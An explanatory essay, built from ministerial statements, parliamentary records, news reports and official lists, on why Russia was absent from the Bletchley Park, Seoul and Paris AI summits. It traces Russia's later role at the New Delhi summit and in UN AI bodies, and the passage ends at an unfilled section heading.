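# Why Russia was absent from the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

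## Bletchley Park, November 2023: the guest list and what Britain said about it

The AI summits are international meetings on artificial intelligence, each hosted by a different government. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, an estate north-west of London. South Korea held the second in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025 and India the fourth in New Delhi in 2026. Ministers, company executives and researchers attend, and governments have used the meetings to agree joint statements about the technology. The first three hosts all invited China. Russia appears on none of the published lists of governments that took part in those three summits or signed their statements.

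There appears to be no public record of why Russia was absent from Bletchley Park. British ministers explained several times why they had invited China, but they do not appear to have said whether they invited Russia or, if not, why. The most likely explanation is Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the breakdown in relations with Britain that followed, but this is an inference from how Britain treated Russia elsewhere.

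### What the summit was for

Britain convened the meeting to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's later *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). "Frontier AI" meant the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the first day, defines it more fully. The definition covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also narrower systems that could do comparable harm. Because it refers to the best models of the moment, what counts as frontier AI changes as the technology improves.

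The signatories worried that people might deliberately misuse AI systems, or that the systems might behave in ways their makers did not intend and could not control. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wrote of a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies in response and support an international research network. The Declaration is not binding, has no enforcement clause and leaves each country free to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

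The Bletchley declaration also has no rules about membership. The signatories resolved to "broaden" their cooperation "with further countries", without saying which ones, and to meet again in 2024. In June 2026 a British minister named the summit series alongside the G7 and the United Nations as a channel for cooperation on AI, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), part of the official record of Parliament. Unlike the G7 and the UN, the series still has no members, and it has no charter. The host government decides whom to invite, and a country it leaves out has no right to a seat and no procedure for appeal.

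Britain could keep Russia out of Bletchley Park by not inviting it. Two weeks later, the United States hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in San Francisco, and Russia took part because it is a member of the forum. The United States was no friendlier to Russia than Britain was, and the Russian Foreign Ministry had complained beforehand about delayed visas. The leader of the Russian delegation, Deputy Prime Minister Alexei Overchuk, told reporters that the summit had paid much attention to AI and its regulation, according to Interfax's *APEC summit paid much attention to digital transformation, matters of AI* (2023).

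### The published list

In June 2023 Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the House of Lords that the attendees were "to be determined" but that the government would have "a broad church", according to Hansard (2023). But in October Paul Scully, another minister in the technology department, said in a written answer that the government wanted a "small but international discussion" and would limit it to around 100 participants, including world leaders and companies. The answer appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business.

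On 31 October, the day before the opening, the government published the names of the governments and organisations it expected. The list, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 27 governments besides Britain's own:

- **Europe:** France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
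- **The Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada and the United States

The rest of the list, more than 90 entries, consists of companies, universities, campaign groups and international bodies. Four of them are Chinese: the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. No Russian company or institute is on the list either.

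The Declaration names the same countries as the attendance list, except that it includes Chile and omits New Zealand. New Zealand joined in October 2024 and was still the only later addition when the government updated the page in February 2025. Ukraine signed at the time. Its representative was Georgiy Dubynskiy, a deputy minister of digital transformation, according to *Ukraine signed international declaration on AI safety* (2023) by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation.

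A country's absence from the guest list means little by itself. UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, relayed a report that only six of the EU's 27 member states had received invitations by early September, and the same six are on the final list. Poland and Sweden were absent, and nobody supposes that Britain was shunning them. Argentina, Mexico and South Africa, all members of the G20 group of large economies, were also absent. Russia's absence looks different mainly because the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council all attended.

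### Why Britain invited China

Britain explained its decision to invite China in more detail than its other choices, and China was the guest it found hardest to justify at home. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed the invitation in September 2023. VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, a Reuters story, quotes him as saying, "We cannot keep the UK public safe from the risks of AI if we ..." Cleverly added that Britain's approach was to protect its institutions and infrastructure, align with partners and engage with China where that served the national interest.

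Scully gave Parliament the same reasoning on 17 October, when an MP asked how inviting China might affect national security (Parallel Parliament, *China*, 2023). He replied that the risks of frontier AI, including misuse leading to biological or cyber attacks, were inherently international, so the government had judged China's attendance to be in the national interest.

In a speech on 26 October, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, described the governments coming to Bletchley Park as "the countries most advanced in using" AI (*UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*). He acknowledged that some people wanted China left out, but said no serious strategy was possible "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023) reported that his predecessor Liz Truss had written to ask him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak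 said in the speech that inviting China had been the right decision, though not an easy one.

Cleverly, Scully and Sunak all argued that China had to attend because of what it could build. Two other officials argued for broad participation. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, wrote that the conversation had to be "truly global" and include "some countries with whom we have profound differences", as PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit* reported a week before the opening. Camrose went further in an interview for City A.M.'s *UK minister*, saying, "We have to try and bring everybody into the same shared risks". He also distinguished safety, which Britain would discuss widely, from innovation in AI, which it "would not want to share with anybody but our allies".

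Camrose's "everybody" is the broadest phrase any British official is known to have used about the summit, and taken literally it would include Russia. But he was answering questions about China, so the remark is weak evidence of a policy on invitations. His and Clifford's comments do suggest that political hostility did not automatically disqualify a country.

Scully's answer about the 100 places contains the one criterion that could have kept a country out. He wrote that the government had "actively considered national security" so that "partnerships and invitees are aligned with our National Security interests". The MP had asked about BGI Group, a Chinese genomics company, and Scully mentioned neither Russia nor any other state, but he was describing invitees in general. If officials applied this criterion to Russia in the autumn of 2023, when Britain was arming Ukraine, it is hard to see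 how Russia would have met it. Nobody has said that officials did apply it to Russia, and they may never have considered Russia at all.

### China's half-place

Britain did not plan to treat all the invited countries equally. When Cleverly announced China's invitation, Britain was still discussing with China and other countries what part each would play, The Independent reported. Downing Street said each country would choose its own representative. Shortly before the summit, the plan was for Chinese officials to attend only the first day. The second day was for "like-minded" countries, with Sunak meeting a small group of companies and experts while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, led a meeting of ministers, according to The Independent.

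Diplomats use "like-minded" to describe states that share a host's political values and security interests. Britain did not include China among the countries it called like-minded. However, *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023) reported that China said it had attended a ministerial meeting on 2 November, so the two days may have been less separate in practice than they were officially.

The arrangement meant that Britain could have invited Russia to the general discussion while excluding it from the closer one. Nothing on the published lists suggests that Russia took part even in the general discussion.

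### What Britain said about Russia

The easily traced parliamentary exchanges, Downing Street briefings and press coverage from that autumn contain no British statement that names Russia in connection with the invitations. One may exist, since a reply to a reporter can go unpublished and a full search of Hansard and the newspaper archives might find something. But the subject did not come up on several occasions when it naturally could have.

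Two of these fell on 24 October, eight days before the summit. In the Lords, Lord Kirkhope of Harrogate called cooperation with the United States, China and the EU vital, and Camrose replied with a list of the bodies through which Britain was working on AI, according to Hansard (2023). No peer asked about Russia. In the Commons, the Foreign Affairs Committee was questioning academics about AI and diplomacy. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP, asked whether Britain should work closely with like-minded countries and then seek "a more general set of principles with countries like China and Russia". Pia Hüsch, of the defence think tank RUSI, warned that without dialogue both states could use the UN to pursue their own ambitions, as they had over the regulation of cyberspace. According to the transcript, the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), nobody asked about inviting Russia to Bletchley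 Park, although Seely had paired it with China, which had an invitation.

On 30 October reporters pressed Sunak's spokesman about the guest list, particularly about reports that Britain had upgraded its invitation to China and addressed it to President Xi Jinping. "I'm not going to get into the ins and outs of invite lists", he said, according to Wingate (2023), in *Downing Street denies AI summit being snubbed by world leaders*. But he defended inviting China, repeating that it was important because the Chinese were world leaders in AI.

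The most direct attempt to get the invitation list came after the summit, on 22 November, when an MP asked the technology secretary to publish it along with the attendance list. Saqib Bhatti, replying for the department six days later, pointed to the attendance list and did not address the request for the invitation list (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). An attendance list does not show whether an absent country declined an invitation or never received one. It is very unlikely that Russia declined an invitation and neither government mentioned it, but no published document rules this out. The documents therefore establish that Russia was absent from Bletchley Park, but not that Britain left it uninvited.

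Russian sources do not settle the matter either. The state news agency TASS reported on the Declaration from London on the day of its release. It summarised the text and named the signatories, including Ukraine, but did not comment on Russia's absence. Two days later the Moscow agency Interfax ran a short item based on Ukrainian media, *Ukraine signs Bletchley Declaration on safe use of AI*.

Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova held a long briefing on 9 November, a week after the summit closed. The published text, *Excerpts from the briefing by Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Maria Zakharova* (2023), covers 18 prepared topics and 23 more raised by journalists, including a church in Sofia and the confiscation of Russian cars in Latvia, but not the AI summit. Zakharova did complain at length about exclusion elsewhere, accusing the United States of using visas to obstruct Russian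 delegates to APEC. If the ministry had felt slighted over Bletchley Park, it might have been expected to protest about that too. Perhaps Moscow had never expected an invitation, or did not think the meeting worth a complaint, but a single briefing is weak evidence for either explanation.

### British practice towards Russia after the invasion

The remaining evidence for why Russia was absent is circumstantial. After February 2022, Britain imposed broad sanctions on Russia and became one of Ukraine's main suppliers of weapons. By November 2023, relations were openly hostile. Sergei Belyaev, who headed the Russian Foreign Ministry department that deals with Britain, accused the British leadership of seeking Russia's "defeat on the battlefield", according to Xinhua's *Russia urges Britain to avoid involvement in Ukraine crisis* (2023).

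Britain had already left Russia out of large international gatherings it hosted. It did not invite Russia to the state funeral of Queen Elizabeth II in September 2022 or to the coronation of King Charles III in May 2023. It invited China to both, and China sent its vice-president each time. The AI summit, which China attended and Russia did not, therefore repeated a combination first seen more than a year earlier. British officials disclosed that Russia had not been invited to the funeral, and Zakharova denounced the omission as immoral. Neither side is known to have said anything comparable about Bletchley Park.

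The funeral is an imperfect guide to the summit because an invitation to a state ceremony is an honour, which the host can withhold with little consequence, whereas governments often discuss shared dangers with adversaries precisely because they are adversaries. Cleverly made that argument for China. Ukraine's presence may have counted against inviting Russia, since a Russian delegation would have sat at the same table as a Ukrainian deputy minister in the second year of the war. No British official is known to have given this reason.

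The evidence strongly suggests that Britain did not invite Russia, but the reason is much less clear. The war, the national security check, or a judgement that Russia was not a leading AI power would each have been enough. Britain was not avoiding every international group that included Russia, however. When Camrose listed for the Lords the groups in which Britain was deeply engaged on AI, he included the United Nations and the G20, and Russia is a member of both.

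## Seoul 2024 and Paris 2025: how the absence continued under new hosts

South Korea held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, but Britain co-hosted it and had a say in who came. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak co-chaired an online leaders' session on the first day. On the second day South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, and Donelan co-chaired a ministers' session in Seoul, according to the programme in the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Singapore's prime minister took part at the invitation of both Yoon and Sunak, according to the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024). Russia's absence from Seoul is therefore weak evidence of what South Korea would have done alone.

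The organisers also appear to have reused Britain's guest list. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the event as a "mini summit" that followed the Bletchley Park invitation list. Of the 27 countries whose ministers signed the closing statement, all but Mexico had attended Bletchley Park or signed the declaration there. Mexico's presence shows that the organisers could add a country, but nobody is known to have proposed adding Russia.

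### Leaders and ministers in Seoul

The hosts kept the leaders' session small. Nam (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*, reported that they invited the leaders of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia, along with the heads of international organisations such as the United Nations. Those nine countries, South Korea and the European Union agreed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). One of its aims is to "protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". The hosts did not invite China to this session, and Russia would have been even less likely to get an invitation.

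The ministers' session included a broader group of countries. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda signed its statement, which does not mention democratic values. A South Korean presidential official said China had accepted an invitation to the session, according to Daum's *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable* (2024), a Korea Herald story. If Russia had come to Seoul, it would almost certainly have attended this session.

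Two official documents differ on which countries took part. The UK Government's published list of participants has 20 governments, whereas 27 countries signed the ministers' statement. China is the only listed government that did not sign, and eight signatories are missing from the list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. Together, the two documents name 28 countries.

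The programme describes a session of 30. Brazil and Ireland, which attended Bletchley Park, would bring the total to 30, but neither document lists them. The British government updated the list three weeks after the summit without explaining the gap. The eight missing governments may have joined remotely or endorsed the text without sending a delegation.

The list is incomplete, so Russia's absence from it would prove little by itself. However, The Washington Times (2024) reported from Seoul that China had joined the summit and Russia had not. It called Russia "another leading player in using AI for weapons and disinformation". The newspaper did not report whether Russia had been invited.

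### South Korea's explanation and its relations with Russia

South Korean officials explained why China was not invited to the leaders' session, but they are not known to have said anything about Russia, in Korean or in English. "The invitation was discussed mainly among those who attended last year's summit", a presidential official told reporters at a briefing on 20 May, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. China had attended Bletchley Park, so the official probably meant the smaller leaders' meeting there, to which Britain had invited the same G7 countries, Singapore and Australia.

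The remark may explain Russia's absence better than it explains China's. If the hosts began with the countries that had been at Bletchley Park, Russia would have been left out without anyone in Seoul deciding to exclude it. This is an inference, but it fits both CSIS's account and the near-identical lists of signatories.

South Korea had its own reasons to keep Russia at a distance by May 2024, though its relations with Moscow were less hostile than Britain's. It had joined the sanctions and export controls that followed the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia had listed it as an "unfriendly" country in March 2022. In March 2024 Russia angered Seoul by vetoing the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. But South Korea had declined to send weapons directly to Ukraine, and the South Korean and Russian embassies in Moscow and Seoul stayed open.

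Relations between South Korea and Russia worsened sharply after the May summit, too late to have influenced its guest list. Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty in June 2024. In October South Korea summoned the Russian ambassador to protest against what it said was the dispatch of North Korean troops to Russia to fight in Ukraine, according to ARY News' *Russian ambassador in Seoul summoned over N.Korea troop deployment* (2024).

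### The military-AI conferences

A separate series of conferences, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), provides better evidence about Russia. The Netherlands organised the first in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley Park, with South Korea as co-host (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). A week beforehand, AFP's *Killer AI?* (2023) reported that Russia "has not been invited over the invasion of Ukraine". Dutch officials told the agency that they had invited China as a key player in technology and AI.

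*U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023), a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News, likewise reported that the organisers had not invited Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. It added that Ukraine did not attend. Russia's presence would therefore not have put the two countries at the same table, as it would have at Bletchley Park.

The official papers neither confirm nor contradict the news agencies. *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), the Dutch foreign and defence ministers' June 2023 letter to parliament about the conference, reports that 80 national delegations attended and more than 50 countries endorsed a joint "call to action". It describes a broad worldwide dialogue as essential for effective regulation and names the United States and China as the two most important players, but does not mention Russia.

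Russia did not endorse the call, despite claims that it did. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, the 57 states that agreed to it included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

South Korea hosted the next conference in September 2024, less than four months after the AI summit. Britain again co-hosted, this time with the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya. Russia was not invited "for the second consecutive time amid international condemnation of its invasion", according to The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) also gave the invasion as the reason for Russia's exclusion. It reported that 96 countries, including China, attended.

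*Global Blueprint for Regulating Military AI Proving Elusive*, a news item in Communications of the ACM, conflicts with these accounts. It lists Russia, China and Israel among the participating countries that refused to back the final document. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) does not resolve the conflict, because it reports that more than 90 states took part and 61 supported the document but does not list the participants.

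The reports that Russia was excluded are more convincing, because The Korea Times and the Canadian foundation both addressed the invitation specifically, while the conflicting item mentions Russia only in passing. The opening speech by South Korea's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, also suggests that no Russian delegation was present. He praised a Ukrainian drone that used AI, saying it had "functioned as David's slingshot" in the war, according to The Star's *Summit to set AI military ‘blueprint’* (2024).

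South Korea co-hosted a conference on AI that left Russia out over the war fifteen months before the AI Seoul Summit. It did much the same four months after the summit, at a conference Britain helped to host. This makes the war a more likely explanation for the guest list in May 2024. The comparison is imperfect, because the two conferences were about the responsible use of weapons, where a country fighting a war of invasion is an especially awkward guest, while the AI summits dealt with civilian technology.

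### Paris: a much larger summit

France held the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state. Britain had capped Bletchley Park at about 100 people. Britain was no longer a host, and France clearly did not follow the earlier guest lists closely, so a British decision probably doesn't explain Russia's absence from Paris.

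The figure of 100 countries includes people from companies, universities and campaign groups as well as officials, so it does not mean that 100 governments sent delegations. Still, 58 countries signed the final declaration, twice as many as at Bletchley Park, so a shortage of places is a poor explanation for Russia's absence from Paris.

France also cannot have invited only leading AI powers, since Djibouti, Monaco and the Vatican signed the *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population*, which the Élysée, the French president's office, released in 2025. Other signatories included Armenia and Kazakhstan, which belong to an economic union with Russia, and Serbia, which has refused to join the European sanctions. Ukraine and China signed too. Close ties with Moscow evidently did not disqualify a country either.

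France had less reason than Britain to choose its guests on security grounds. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris declaration is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and development. A footnote limits it to civilian applications, which the French text describes as "in line with" the earlier summits. If France deliberately left Russia out, the war is the obvious reason.

### Who signed in Paris

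Published counts of the signatories range from 58 to 61. The Élysée's list has 60 entries: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The English text from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists the same 60. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) correctly gave the number of countries as 58.

CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, while TASS's *US, UK do not sign final declaration of AI summit in Paris* reported 61 countries. The source of the extra signatory is unclear, though an early version of the list may have differed slightly. It was not Russia, since a Russian state agency reporting from Paris would hardly have overlooked its own country's signature.

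Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that the United States and Britain attended but did not sign. According to CSIS, a British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also missing from the list of Paris signatories, although all four attended Bletchley Park and signed the ministers' statement in Seoul.

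A country could therefore be missing from the list of signatories because France had not invited it, because it had declined to come, or because it came but disliked the text. Russia is unlikely to have attended without signing. TASS would normally have reported a Russian delegation, but it did not mention one when it discussed the American and British refusals and named the two co-chairs.

### France, India and the missing explanation

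Neither the Élysée nor the Kremlin is known to have said whether France invited Russia. *AI Action Summit* (2025), the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' description of the preparations, mentions a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions and more than 800 people in preparatory groups. It gives no criteria for invitations and does not mention Russia.

When France hosted the AI summit, it was supplying weapons to Ukraine and applying the European Union's sanctions against Russia. In June 2024 it had commemorated the 80th anniversary of the Normandy landings without Russia, and the Élysée said the war was the reason. This makes it more plausible that France kept Russia away from the summit for the same reason, but a military commemoration is a delicate occasion for a country at war, and the Élysée may have applied a different standard to a technology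 conference.

There is no evidence that India asked France to invite Russia to the Paris summit, or that its role as co-chair affected the guest list. Its ties with Russia might have led it to favour an invitation. It has bought Russian weapons for decades, it increased its purchases of Russian oil after 2022, and its prime minister, Narendra Modi, visited Moscow seven months before the summit. But India may have had little control over invitations to an event in Paris, or may not have thought the matter worth raising.

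The table sets out what is known about the three summits. The last column gives the hosts' own explanations of their guest lists, none of which mentions Russia.

| Summit | Size | China's place | Russia's place | Host's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 100 people; 28 governments, including Britain's | Attended and signed; Britain planned a second day without it | Absent from the attendance list and the declaration | Britain wanted a small discussion and called China a leading AI nation; nothing known on Russia |
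| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU at the leaders' session; about 30 countries at the ministers' session | Ministers' session only; did not sign | Absent from the participants list and both statements; reported not to have joined | Officials discussed invitations mainly among Bletchley Park attendees; nothing known on Russia |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries; 58 countries signed | Signed | Absent from the list of signatories | None known |

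## After Paris: Russia in the other forums on AI

Russia has no part in the two lasting projects that came out of the first three summits, a scientific report on AI safety and a network of government institutes that test AI models. But it stayed active on AI elsewhere, mainly at the United Nations, and it joined the summit series in February 2026, when India hosted.

### The safety report and the institutes

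The governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support a survey of research on advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Thirty countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD nominated people to the panel that advised on the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The thirty countries were the 28 that attended Bletchley Park, plus Chile and Mexico, which had signed summit statements. China and Ukraine each had a nominee, but Russia did not. Because the list of countries matches participation in the summits exactly, Russia's absence from the panel was probably not a separate decision. The organisers seem to have asked the countries already taking part in the summits.

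Panel members read and comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report says. Having a nominee lets a government see the report early and raise objections. Russia loses little by not having one, since anyone can download the finished report.

The network of institutes grew out of the leaders' session in Seoul. When it first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They compare methods for testing AI models and run joint tests. In July 2025, for example, they held an exercise on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that covered leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain's institute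 as coordinator.

Membership of the network is probably more useful to a government than a seat on the panel, because practical experience of testing is hard to get from a published report. China attended all three summits but is not a member of the network, so an invitation to Bletchley Park or to the ministers' session in Seoul would probably not have brought Russia into it.

### Russians on the UN's expert bodies

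On 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley Park summit opened, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a High-level Advisory Body on AI with about 40 members. One of them was Anna Abramova, who directs the AI Centre at MGIMO, the Moscow university where the Russian Foreign Ministry trains diplomats. Members served in a personal capacity, so Abramova did not formally represent Russia, but her appointment gave a Russian specialist a place in the UN's discussion of AI when Russia was absent from the British summit.

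In September 2024 the advisory body recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. UN members included both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a technology agreement annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. Russia opposed parts of the pact and proposed an amendment, which the General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider. In August 2025 the Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

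The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, including an expert nominated by Russia, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee. Its representative said the nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest.

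The panel will publish a yearly assessment of existing AI research, much as Bengio's group does, but it will cover more than safety. Russia therefore has roughly the place at the UN that it lacks on the International AI Safety Report. Ukraine could object to the Russian nominee but could not block the appointment, whereas the host of an AI summit can exclude a country without a vote.

### New Delhi, February 2026

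A few days after the panel's term began, India opened the fourth summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit. The Indian news outlet OrissaPOST reported beforehand that Maxim Oreshkin, President Vladimir Putin's economic aide and deputy chief of staff, would lead a large Russian delegation. A Kremlin source told the Indian news agency PTI that the delegation would focus on "secure, trusted, and sovereign AI", according to Nagaland Post. The source also mentioned partnerships within BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

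These reports describe the plan but do not confirm that Oreshkin made the trip. Abramova did take part, according to the MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Takes Part in the International India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

Russia also endorsed the summit's declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists Russia among the endorsers, along with China, Ukraine, Britain and the United States. The Indian news site ThePrint also names Russia, in a report that quotes an official release and gives the total as 88 countries and international organisations. The ministry's list now has at least 92 entries, probably because others joined later.

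India does not appear to have published its invitation to Russia, but there is little doubt that it sent one. The Kremlin was preparing a delegation under a senior official, and the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) was issued in the name of "participants from countries and international organizations, gathered in New Delhi".

The endorsement committed Russia to very little. The declaration is non-binding, and Fortune (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Its seven themes include access to AI resources, economic growth, science and training. Only one, "secure & trusted AI", comes close to the subject of the Bletchley Park summit.

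The New Delhi summit is the best available evidence that Russia's absence depended on the host. The Paris summit had also drawn people from more than 100 countries, and its declaration was also mainly about access and development, so neither size nor subject explains why Russia was missing in 2025 and present in 2026. India had never joined the sanctions against Russia, and Modi had received Putin in New Delhi two months before the summit. Russia's endorsement of the summit's text did not stop Ukraine or Britain from endorsing it too.

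The diplomatic climate had changed as well as the host. The United States resumed high-level talks with Russia a week after the Paris summit, and by 2026 it was less unusual for Western governments to meet Russian officials. Switzerland, which has adopted most of the European Union's sanctions, is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. If Russia attends that one too, the change in climate will look more important than India's friendship.

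### Shanghai and Geneva, July 2026

In July 2026 Russia signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China promotes. The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had proposed it in Shanghai a year earlier. For Russia, membership has an advantage over the summits, because a founding member does not need an invitation from each new host.

China proposed the organisation even though it had attended Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, so the organisation is not a group for countries that the summits shut out. Given how close Russia and China have become since 2022, Russia might well have signed even if it had attended all three summits.

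The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance also met for the first time that month, in Geneva, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The dialogue is open to all UN members, so Russia needed no host's approval to take part. Russia later used the co-chairs' summary of the meeting to draft a General Assembly resolution. Some delegations accused it of quoting the summary selectively, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

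### The Russian resolution of November 2026

In late November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions and includes every UN member, approved the Russian draft. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), an item in the Moscow business newspaper Kommersant (Коммерсантъ), reported 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 42 abstentions, and listed Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors.

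EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which is based on a UN press release, gives the same votes for and against but 47 abstentions. It also gives 47 abstentions for a trade resolution that the committee approved in the same batch, so it may have repeated one figure by mistake. Either way, more countries voted for the draft than against it, but those in favor made up less than half of the UN's 193 members.

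The draft has 13 paragraphs and leaves out military uses of AI. According to РАПСИ, which cites Russia's UN mission, the draft's main purpose is to support the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue and review their first year. It affirms that the UN should have the central coordinating role in the global discussion of AI. It also covers technology transfer, help for countries with little technical capacity, cultural and linguistic diversity, and "digital sovereignty", meaning a state's control over its own data and technology. One provision requires that human rights be respected throughout the life cycle of AI systems, Коммерсантъ reported.

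The draft is mainly about who gets access to AI and where governments should discuss it. Very little of it concerns the dangers that governments met at Bletchley Park to address.

Western governments objected largely to the procedure, at least in public. As EconoTimes reported, the European Union, represented by Ireland, complained that the draft broke with an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had properly begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. The United States objected to the substance, saying that the draft favoured particular technologies, and RAPSI's account suggests that the dispute was over open-source software. None of these governments mentioned the war in Ukraine in their reported objections.

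Some countries outside the Western group had reservations. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the next dialogue.

Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Moscow had not set out to split the consensus on AI, according to РАПСИ. He said Russia had removed the most contentious passages during the negotiations. But the vote did split the consensus, since the Assembly had set up the panel and the dialogue without a vote in 2025, and fifteen months later 57 countries voted against a text meant to support them. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. It will probably pass, because the same countries vote there, but it would not be binding.

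### Moscow's complaint

After the vote Chumakov told Russian state media that the draft's supporters wanted to develop their own technology without taking orders from "a handful of states and corporations" (Sputnik, *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026). He also said that Western countries had used pretexts to delay decisions, particularly on sharing technology and on development aid. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Алешин, 2026), published on the state broadcaster's news site, Vesti, reports that those who wrote the draft stress that AI must not become the monopoly of chosen states or companies.

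Russia had made a similar case the month before, at its third summit with African countries, in Moscow. In their joint declaration, Russia and the African countries called for equal access to training data, computing power, software and hardware, and for "non-discriminatory" approaches to AI standards and risk management, according to *Россия и Африка поддержали недискриминационные подходы к стандартам ИИ* (2026), a report by the state news agency RIA Novosti.

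Other countries share the basic worry. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, told the General Assembly in February that rules on AI must guarantee developing countries a fair part in them, the United Nations reported. Many people at the New Delhi summit hoped to stop a few American and Chinese companies from keeping most of the benefits of AI, according to Fortune.

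Fortune's wording points to a weakness in the Russian version of the complaint. Chumakov criticised the West, but China is one of the two countries that dominate the technology. The complaint also does not mention the AI summits. Russian officials seem to object to Western control of AI in general, and there is no sign that the summ guest lists from 2023 to 2025 were a particular grievance.

### The talks that Russia is still outside

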